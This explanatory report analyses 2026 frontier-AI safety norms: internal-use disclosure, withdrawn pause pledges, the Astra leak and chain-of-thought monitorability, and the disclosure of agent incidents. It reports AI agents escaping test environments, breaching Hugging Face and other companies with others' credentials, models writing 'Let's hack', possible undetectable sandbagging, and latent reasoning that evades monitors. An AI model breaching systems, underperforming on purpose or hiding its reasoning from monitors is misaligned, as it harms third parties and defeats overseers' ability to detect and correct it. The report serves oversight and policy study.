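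By July 2026 the argument had moved from whether these companies published tests to what the tests covered. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers rated Google DeepMind's model cards as slightly less detailed than Anthropic's and OpenAI's but far more detailed than most others. Public criticism had evidently helped get xAI to publish its assessments, but the reviewers found "gaping holes" in them, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research.

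### What developers could disclose about internal use

A norm about system cards mostly concerns released models. Charnock and colleagues try to specify what an equivalent for internally deployed models would contain. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can also use it. Their questions cover what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply, and who governs their use.

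They would start with four disclosures that they think offer large benefits for little risk:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- broadly how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models;
- what safeguards are in place;
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

A developer could answer most of the first question by stating its position, without disclosing anything about a particular model. To answer the last question, it would have to give a number that describes its practice, which would be more valuable to rivals trying to learn whether they are unusually cautious.

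Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report on internal use to a section in a system card, because much of that use is unrelated to any particular release. They suggest a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. To protect commercial plans, a developer could tell regulators which model family an internal system belongs to, then tell the public after a short delay.

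Besides the risks to competition, security and reputation, they identify two that directly affect norms. A company that expects to publish its findings may avoid examining its own practices too closely, and a developer that learns of a rival's weak safeguards may use them to justify its own. The second risk is the pessimism mechanism that Carnegie and Carson described for nuclear programmes. Confidential reports to regulators would reduce it only by keeping rivals ignorant. A published minimum standard seems a better remedy, because a developer could then compare itself with the standard instead of its most careless competitor.

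Verification is the bigger problem. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can inspect its systems, but they think it has little incentive to do so, partly because its statements leave a record that regulators can use later. That record deters a developer only if it expects the truth to come out eventually. The truth about a serious accident probably would, but a false figure for the share of code that humans review could go unnoticed for years.

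### Tests that stay inside companies

The safety tests that developers publish may not be the ones they rely on. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a method for scoring a model's answers. The participants from industry said they made decisions about their own products using internal evaluations, not published benchmarks. These evaluations drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies rarely share them or let outsiders examine them.

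The builders of public benchmarks often did not know whether anyone used them. One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publication. One participant thought companies often developed and promoted benchmarks as part of a publicity campaign.

Companies have a good reason to keep test questions private. A later model may train on published questions, a problem called train-test overlap, in which case its score would mean little. But a company can withhold the questions and still describe what it tested, how it scored the answers and what result would have delayed the launch. Li and colleagues similarly ask companies to publish at least a general account of their methods.

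Five interviews are a small basis for conclusions about an industry. The researchers found participants mainly through their own contacts, and the benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, not weapons or loss of control. Still, the finding should worry anyone who ranks companies by public benchmarks, as the Future of Life Institute partly does, because a high score may be a poor guide to the tests on which a company bases its decisions.

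### A pledge withdrawn

Until early 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's capabilities. In a footnote to version 2, it qualified this promise, saying it might lower the required safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, when it replaced the policy with version 3.0. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

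The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. In December 2025, METR had counted conditions for halting development in all four companies' frameworks. But the versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks that it reviewed already allowed weaker safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones, an exception that doesn't appear in a tally of elements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

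One argument for Anthropic's change is that if one developer stops while the others continue, the most cautious company loses influence and the risk may hardly fall. Another is that a pledge the developer would not keep under pressure misleads everyone who relies on it, so an honest conditional policy could be better than a bolder one that nobody believes. The institute's reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B-, and credited the company with outside reviews of its risk reports. But one reviewer argued that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

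The threshold model helps explain why. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. None offered to stop first, and when every developer's threshold is that high, all of them may sincerely prefer a joint pause without any of them starting one. A company that pledged unconditionally to pause would have a threshold of zero, and others could then follow. Anthropic's old promise, even with its exception, was closer to such a pledge than its new policy is. Conditional pledges can still work if someone arranges for all the developers to stop at once, but the companies had not said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who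 would decide.

Anthropic had to retreat in public. Earlier versions of its policy remained available for comparison, and METR's index, *Published company policies*, included version 3.1 by mid-2026. Critics could identify the missing promise and demand its return, and rivals learned that they had less reason to expect Anthropic to stop alone. If Anthropic had kept the old wording and privately decided to ignore it, rivals would have gone on believing in a restraint that no longer existed, and nobody outside the company would have known to object.

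## Readable reasoning: a norm tested by an undisclosed design

Developers had written much less about whether a model's reasoning should stay readable than about when they would pause, but many safety researchers treated readable reasoning as one of the industry's few firm norms. In September 2026, a leak suggested that OpenAI had adopted a design that could undermine it. For several days, people argued about whether the company had broken a rule that nobody had properly written down. Much of the argument was about one ratio from OpenAI's chief scientist.

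### Why written reasoning helps oversight

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words). To produce each token, a transformer passes information through its stack of layers once, so a model with 100 layers gets 100 steps of processing in a row. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results, which make up its chain of thought, and read them back on later passes.

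*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning is useful to overseers. In an ordinary transformer, information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text the model has written, so on a hard enough task, some of the reasoning has to appear in that text. People can usually read it because models learn to write from human language. Models also tend to write out their reasoning on tasks where they don't need to, though overseers can rely on this less.

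An automated monitor can read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious passages, so that the developer can block or review what the model does next. Developers mostly reward reasoning models for their final answers, without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning, so training has put little pressure on the models to make their reasoning look innocent. Some models that misbehaved in tests wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. Monitors still miss some misbehavior, because a model may leave out part of its reasoning and some harmful acts need very little.

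### How recurrent depth could reduce it

The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates recurrent depth with a four-layer model that runs through its second and third layers three times before it produces any output. The order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so four layers provide eight steps of processing.

Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 steps in a row. A model with 100 layers needs ten passes and has to write something down between passes, so a monitor gets nine chances to notice the plan. If loops double the depth to 200, the model needs five passes and the monitor gets four chances. If loops raise the depth to 1,000, the model can finish the plan without writing anything down. Its intermediate results would exist only as long lists of numbers, which researchers cannot yet read reliably. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and call a model's private language of numbers "neuralese".

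The technique is commercially attractive because it lets a developer get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Fortune (2026) noted that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models. A developer that avoids loops may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, and Bicchieri's norms matter in this kind of conflict.

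A developer would also have reasons to limit looping. A repeated layer only reuses parameters the model already has, whereas a new layer adds capacity to learn more. Each loop also uses computing power that could have gone toward generating more tokens. Transformers learn to reason partly from written human reasoning, so it is hard to train one to reason at length without words.

### A mild request

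More than 40 people wrote the July 2025 paper. They included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, as well as METR, Redwood Research (a nonprofit that works on AI safety) and the UK's AI Security Institute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among them. They wrote as individuals and noted that their employers didn't necessarily share their views.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards once credible tests existed, and consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. They worded their advice on new designs very cautiously. A developer "might consider whether to proceed with a novel model architecture" that lacked a monitorable chain of thought, and then document its decision in the system card if it released the model. They also gave an example in which a developer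 could reasonably accept slightly less monitorability in return for a model with better aims.

A developer could therefore have given up readable reasoning entirely, explained why in a system card, and done everything the paper asked. The paper did not ask for firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its current form, warning that they might get in the way of better safety methods, such as training a model to reason in safer ways.

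They also thought new designs were only one of several threats to readable reasoning. More reinforcement learning could make a model's notes drift from ordinary English. A developer that rewarded tidy or inoffensive reasoning could teach the model to hide what it was doing. Even training that rewarded only final answers might affect the notes indirectly, because the same parts of the model produce both.

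### How the request became a taboo

The request grew stronger as others retold it. VentureBeat reported in July 2025 that scientists had abandoned their companies' rivalry to issue a "joint warning". In September 2026, The Information described a joint statement by researchers at rival companies who wanted the industry to work together to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised it in *Astra is hard to monitor* as a statement telling developers not to do things like this. According to the Spanish-language outlet Infobae, he had also called readable reasoning a taboo that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to establish. Someone who had read only these later versions would have expected the paper to contain a prohibition.

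*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, probably helped too. In it, a leading company adopts neuralese in March 2027. The scenario gave the feared design a memorable name and discussed it as a step towards AI systems that could escape human monitoring. Experience also gave people better reasons to value readable reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood who helped investigate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

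OpenAI had taken the clearest public position of any developer before September 2026. In March it started to report in its system cards how well a model could control its own chain of thought, since a model with good control could hide its plans. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI wrote that its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor but might not remain so. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, called monitorability an important part of the company's safety strategy and released most of the data behind its tests.

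Anthropic and Google shared a position through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with OpenAI and Microsoft. The forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommended in January that developers make monitorability a key metric in their decisions and, all else equal, prefer designs that need written reasoning. That preference doesn't cover cases where another design is cheaper to run, so the brief gave little guidance on the choice OpenAI would face with Astra.

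Developers had also disclosed some evidence about their practice. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic admitted in a risk report that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, which the 2025 authors had warned against. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none disclosed all four of the indicators it recommended, which cover how natural and faithful the reasoning is and how well monitors work.

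People therefore had good evidence that researchers at the leading developers approved of readable reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the developers were avoiding looped designs. Nobody had seen a looped design in a frontier model, but developers don't publish how those models are designed.

### The first days of September

The Information published its report on Astra's recurrent depth on the evening of 1 September, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. It also reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a technical overview published the next day, explains that the method reportedly resembles one in a 2025 paper by Geiping and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues had cited the Geiping paper as an example of research that could make reasoning unreadable.

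The report described the limitation as not necessarily a significant problem for Astra, and it did not claim that Astra was unreadable. The larger worry was what would happen if developers took the technique further.

Greenblatt wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He also inferred from the article that Astra used only limited recurrence and still depended on written reasoning. He was most concerned that developers would scale the technique up until models reasoned almost entirely in numbers. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said he was extremely concerned, though he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He wrote that if OpenAI pushed further, it could massively increase the recurrence and destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, wrote that if the report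 was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He said he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorability that "confused reporting" might start. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", released in 2023. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Astra*).

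The race Pachocki worried about resembles the collapse in the earlier example of five developers. Rivals that thought OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning would have had less reason to keep it themselves. Pachocki tried to correct that belief by giving a figure for depth, without describing the design.

After Pachocki disclosed the figure, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, wrote that the design was less bad than he had assumed. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for speaking up and urged him to help set an industry-wide standard. Both had long worried about this technique, so their response suggests that a developer can calm informed critics by disclosing one well-chosen fact, though they had to take Pachocki's word for it.

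Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the norm. He thought readable chains of thought had always been too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop, and that it made no sense to turn them into a principle. He also objected to the leak, arguing that publishing a technical method helps other developers copy it, so the public interest in publishing should be extraordinary. He would neither confirm nor deny the report.

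On 3 September, Hashim wrote that OpenAI had answered his request for more detail by referring him to Pachocki's post. OpenAI released Astra that week with a system card that described the loss of monitorability at length.

### What OpenAI said about Astra's monitorability

OpenAI reported in the system card that Astra was less monitorable than its earlier models, and that it took the decline very seriously. The company expected to be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour if later models declined similarly. Researchers had given Astra more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about how to reason. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported that when Astra's notes were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed the instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some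 successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

OpenAI also found that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model secretly tried to underperform on a test. This matters for other safety results because a developer needs to know that a model was really trying when it failed a test of dangerous skills.

Korbak, who had joined OpenAI by then and was studying the decline, said that monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions still worked reliably. In one test, Astra had to solve a hidden maths problem while working on something else, and a monitor with access to everything always noticed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was much better than earlier GPT models at solving maths problems without writing out its reasoning, but cautioned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. The institute did not have time to finish testing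 whether Astra could evade monitors while acting as an agent.

Outsiders could now compare The Information's report with several statements by the company and its staff:

| Question | What OpenAI or its staff said |
|---|---|
| Had monitorability fallen? | Confirmed in the system card, with figures |
| Was Astra a neuralese model? | Denied by the company and by staff |
| How deep was its computation? | Within a factor of two of GPT-4, whose number of layers OpenAI never disclosed |
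| Did it loop its layers? | Not denied in Pachocki's reply, and described inconsistently by commentators afterwards |
| Had the design caused the decline? | Staff blamed greater capability and said that changes to the architecture were not the cause |
| How far would later models go? | Not answered in Pachocki's reply; the system card mentioned a limit without giving it |

A week after the leak, well-informed readers still disagreed about what OpenAI had admitted. Mowshowitz treated the use of a small amount of recurrent depth as settled, and wrote that OpenAI thought it had a minor but nonzero effect on monitorability. A day later, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still referred to "architecture rumors".

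Outsiders also could not tell from Pachocki's ratio whether Astra could draw directly on results from deep inside its processing of earlier tokens, as models with some recurrent designs can. Such a model might continue its hidden reasoning from one token to the next while its visible text is only filler, even if it loops just a few times per token.

### Whether OpenAI crossed a line

Hashim reports that some researchers saw any step that might weaken readable reasoning as "crossing the Rubicon", because they wanted a norm that no developer would ever trade readable reasoning for performance. The argument that OpenAI had crossed a line therefore doesn't depend on Astra being dangerous. A rule against all looping has the advantage of being simple. Once a developer loops its layers a little, nobody can say how many loops should be the limit, and each increase will look small compared with the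 last.

The best reply is that a model's depth matters however a developer obtains it. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody accused OpenAI of breaking a norm by doubling the number. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write *AI 2027*, illustrates the point with invented figures of 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. A rival could have built an ordinary model with 180 layers that did just as much computation between written reasoning steps.

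This is a good defence of Astra, but a weaker defence of designs that might follow it. Adding real layers makes a model bigger, while looping the existing ones adds depth without increasing its size. A low limit on loops could be hard to maintain if more loops worked better and rivals began to use them. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took roughly this view. He wasn't too worried about a model with twice the effective layers of GPT-4, but thought the risk of developers gradually moving to large numbers of loops was very serious.

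Achiam's argument is stronger than the angry responses to it suggested. If monitoring will eventually fail, an industry that organises its safety efforts around it could be badly exposed when it does. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this was no reason to break a useful method before anyone had a long-term replacement. Shavit seems right about the timing, but Achiam also seems right that the industry needs alternatives. By October OpenAI had added probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, while still using other models to read the reasoning, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

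The dispute about the design may also have distracted people from a bigger problem. OpenAI attributed the decline to more capable models doing more without writing anything down and having better control over what they write. Mowshowitz doubted that this fully explained the drop, which was larger than past trends would have predicted. OpenAI's March study found that reinforcement learning made models much worse at controlling their reasoning, but Korbak found that Astra got better at it during the same kind of training. The loops may have contributed, or something in the training may have accidentally put pressure on the reasoning.

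The outlook was worse if OpenAI was right, because every developer that built a more capable model would then lose some monitorability, whatever design it used. A ban on recurrent depth would only slow the decline, and developers could all keep to the taboo and still end up with models they couldn't monitor.

### Two kinds of rule

A written norm could restrict either designs or results. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, posted before the leak on the forum page of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, favours restricting results. Developers would agree to use a model internally only if it failed, in tests, to carry out sophisticated sabotage without being caught by a monitor. The tests would have to bring out the model's full abilities, but the monitor could use any method, including tools that read the model's internal activity. Developers could use any design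 that passed and wouldn't have to reveal it.

Such a rule would catch a decline from any cause, which a ban on one design would not. But a developer can test a model only after paying to train it, and staff who then wanted to reject it would be arguing against a finished and probably very profitable product. A restriction on designs applies before the company has spent the money. The tests are also difficult, as OpenAI's own doubts about catching covert underperformance show.

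Nine days after the leak, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested a way for outsiders to check designs without developers having to publish them. Developers would report opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of reasoning steps a model can perform without writing anything readable. Researchers at Google DeepMind had defined the measure earlier in 2026, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns it into something companies can calculate.

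An outside evaluator would verify the figure, possibly without seeing the design, because interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false statements might be enough. Redwood also suggested expressing depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose weights are public, which would let readers calculate the actual depth. They could not do so from Pachocki's ratio, because he had compared Astra with a model whose depth was secret.

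The proposal covers unreleased models, including research prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would also publish a policy on which designs they consider risky and how they weigh performance against monitorability. They would give up some secrecy, as Redwood acknowledged. But rivals would have a reason to believe that a competitor was holding back from risky designs, so the proposal fits the problem better than another joint declaration on the value of readable reasoning, which would give them no such reason.

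Dean Ball, a policy specialist at OpenAI, compared the dispute to arguing on social media about the finances of a company nobody had audited, and called for laws that would establish independent technical assessment. Mowshowitz agreed with the remedy but was more forgiving of the panic, since people without reliable information have few other ways to defend a taboo.

### The exchange in October

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, another author of the 2025 paper, over their handling of sensitive information. The three dispute OpenAI's reasons. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that OpenAI and other frontier developers "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability" as long as they relied on monitorability for safety. Fifteen months earlier, they had suggested only that developers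 might consider whether to proceed.

The letter also shows that people at several companies had been privately trying to agree on a written norm. Balesni had been leading work at OpenAI on commitments across companies to prevent the loss of monitorability, and board members and senior executives knew about it. The three denied being behind the leak and said the article had undermined this work. That damage is plausible, since a company under public attack may become more guarded in negotiations. But the leak also led to Pachocki's figure and Redwood's proposal, and without it outsiders might not have known there was anything to negotiate.

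In its 9 October reply, which Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". An OpenAI research leader had told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reported that OpenAI agreed with the recommendations.

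In their letter, the researchers asked developers to stop making changes that reduce monitorability, but OpenAI agreed to less in its public statement. It agreed that the industry needed a commitment, without setting out what it should contain or promising to act before others did. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support whatever it really thought, because it could hardly have announced that it no longer cared about monitorability. The statement is still useful because critics can quote it if OpenAI refuses to sign a reasonable commitment.

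### Where the other developers stand

The best evidence on Anthropic's position is the Frontier Model Forum's brief, the work of individual researchers, and the company's admission that it had trained on the chain of thought by mistake, all of which predate the leak. After the leak, Nanda of Google DeepMind said publicly that losing readable reasoning would be a major tragedy, but he was not announcing company policy. DeepMind's researchers had also supplied the measure of depth that Redwood's proposal relies on.

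Meta's and xAI's positions are harder to establish. Joshua Saxe of Meta was an author of the 2025 paper in a personal capacity. The paper listed no author under xAI, although it listed xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks under the Center for AI Safety. A rival could not tell from this whether either company was using loops or would agree to limit them.

None of the texts in the dispute binds a developer. Redwood's document is a proposal, and the letter described the commitments across companies as work in progress. OpenAI came closest to a promise in the Astra system card, which said the company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI did not name the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell when a model has crossed it.

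Pachocki argued that voluntary policies should develop into widely mandated safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. *Suspicious Minds*, by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), also argued in November that developers must not make models more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise them.

Outside assessors may provide some evidence sooner. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the four, Apollo Research, will examine the company's claim that it could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers. Assessing that claim would help even if the design stayed secret, but it would cover only one developer. Assessors elsewhere may have less access. Anthropic's agreement with METR,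 for example, excluded model architectures.

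## How agent incidents became public in 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into other organisations' systems without permission while developers were training or testing them. Agents are models that use tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps. The victims had logs of what happened, and contractors ran some of the tests, so a developer couldn't count on keeping an incident secret. People who argued about Astra's design, by contrast, had only a leak and OpenAI's replies to go on, because a model's architecture leaves no trace outside the company that built it. Developers had no settled custom on how soon to report an incident, and the dates of their reports give some idea of whether one was forming.

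### The cases and their dates

The table lists the main cases up to December 2026, roughly in the order in which the public heard of them.

| Developer and outside system | Event | Developer knew | Public knew | Who revealed it | What the developer then said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report |
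| Anthropic: three organisations | from April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Explained the incidents and its fixes, and urged rivals to check their own tests |
| Meta: one company | unclear | unclear | 5 August | The Information | Confirmed the report, blamed a contractor's mistake and promised more detail |
| Anthropic: a fourth case | unclear | unclear | by 10 September | Anthropic | Added it to the earlier three |
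| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | August | unclear; government told on 10 September | OpenAI, to the government | Notified the government |
| OpenAI: an outside chatbot | 20 September | within minutes | by 25 September | OpenAI | Reported the episode itself |
| Google: three companies | May | unclear | September | The Wall Street Journal | Confirmed the report |
| OpenAI: over 80 losses of control in testing, 27 of them already public | various | unclear | 16 November (the total) | California's attorney general | Said the state was singling it out |

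Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced the intrusion three days after it ended. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not know which model had powered it. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI staff to strange activity inside their own network. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and found that they were probably investigating the same incident. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible.

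The dates give the following delays, with a range where only the month of an event is public:

| Case | Event to developer's knowledge | Knowledge to disclosure | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days |
| Anthropic: earliest incident | 85–114 days | 6 days | 91–120 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal (disclosure to the government) | 32–91 days | 10–40 days | 72–101 days |
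| OpenAI: an outside chatbot | minutes | 5 days or less | 5 days or less |
| Google: three companies | unclear | unclear | 93–152 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic published within a week of understanding their July cases. Discovery was much slower, and Anthropic took about three to four months to find its earliest incident. A developer could therefore follow a norm of prompt disclosure and still leave the public uninformed for months, because the norm applies only once the developer has found something. The norm also gives developers no reason to look for incidents they would rather not know about. OpenAI was slower to disclose the Medicare case, which it knew about for at least ten days, and perhaps 40, before it told the Australian government.

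The figure of nine days for Hugging Face also depends on what counts as a company knowing something. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to earlier signals that OpenAI had listed in its technical report of 26 August. By 26 May one of its teams had seen an agent use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to agents in a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another alert led them to an internal server that agents had compromised. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

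OpenAI wrote that the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. It conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also disclosed in the same report that agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials as early as 13 May, 105 days before the report came out. The company disclosed the main attack quickly but took much longer to disclose the events that led up to it.

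### How far one disclosure led to the next

The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents on 19 July came from its monitoring, but Hugging Face's announcement gave OpenAI's responders something to match their evidence against. The announcement also left OpenAI little choice about going public. By 20 July Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, so Hugging Face could probably have identified OpenAI without any help.

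The link from OpenAI's announcement to Anthropic's review is the clearest in the series. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cited the announcement and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began its own review two days after the announcement. It suspended all its cyber tests the same day, had identified the three incidents by 24 July and told the victims on 27 July. *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, of which six were affected.

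Two of the three victims had not noticed anything, according to The State of AI. Anthropic had evidently not noticed either, although it had held the records since April. OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to search them. Without that announcement, the incidents could easily have stayed in Anthropic's logs for years.

Meta's case became public through *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann), a report in The Information that cited people familiar with the matter. It said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the story on 5 August, six days after Anthropic's disclosure. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the outside firm that ran the test, in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic, by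 contrast, had said that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Meta also told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts, according to *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026).

Google took the longest to disclose its incidents. Its Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted to incidents, and Anthropic had publicly asked its rivals to check their records. Google may not have checked, may have found the incidents and kept quiet, or may have found them very late and been preparing a statement. Only the last possibility fits easily with Google feeling bound by a norm of prompt disclosure.

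In October, the Canadian developer Cohere said that a rival's model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). This was an attempt, not a breach, and Cohere has a commercial interest in raising doubts about a competitor. But the case shows that developers can expose problems in one another's models when they have access to them, which they lack when a model is used only in-house.

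OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's, but there is no similar link between Anthropic's and Meta's or Google's. Journalists may have pursued the Meta and Google stories because the earlier disclosures had made the subject news. If so, disclosure did spread, but through reporters' interest rather than the companies' sense of what they owed the public.

### A norm of disclosure, or something else

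If developers felt bound by a norm of prompt disclosure, they would report incidents that nobody else was likely to uncover. Anthropic's July disclosure comes closest to this. Most of the victims were unaware, no journalist had the story, and the company could have fixed the problem quietly. In September, Anthropic came forward with a fourth case, which *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on the 10th. Anthropic also asked other developers to run similar reviews, which put on record an expectation that they should.

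But Anthropic had told the three victims and its testing partner on 27 July. From then on, at least four outside organisations could have made the incidents public, and a company in that position may prefer to disclose them itself. Anthropic also risked less damage to its reputation by disclosing second than OpenAI had by disclosing first. OpenAI's agents had carried out a coordinated attack that lasted days, so Anthropic's three smaller incidents were bound to look less alarming. A developer can benefit from disclosing after a rival does, even if it feels no obligation to disclose.

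Fear of exposure is enough to explain OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, without any norm. It could also explain why Meta and Google confirmed what reporters had already found out. It fits OpenAI's later report about the chatbot less well, because the chatbot's owner would probably never have noticed the incident. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, although California alleges that the run continued for another two hours. The Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's pause in training shows that the company had reported the episode by 25 September. But California had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack that month, so OpenAI also had a reason to appear candid.

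A shared contractor could account for much of the remaining pattern. The passage that Willison (2026) quotes from the report on Google links Irregular to the incidents in May and to similar ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If one firm makes the same mistake for several customers, their incidents will be similar and tend to surface together. After Anthropic alerted its testing partner, that firm had good reason to re-examine its work for other clients, and the Meta story broke nine days later. This is a guess about events inside a private company, but it would explain the cluster without any change in developers' views of their obligations to the public.

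Sharing a contractor doesn't explain how the series began, though. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors let the models reach the internet in the Meta and Anthropic cases, whereas OpenAI's agent found its own way out. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic published its findings and Google, another customer of the same firm, apparently chose not to after similar events.

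Legal duties to report certain incidents may have prompted some of the notices, especially those to victims and governments. This would help explain a pattern that California describes in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The public knew of 27 of these incidents. According to Inc. Russia, the complaint also says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations about intrusions, most of which had never become public.

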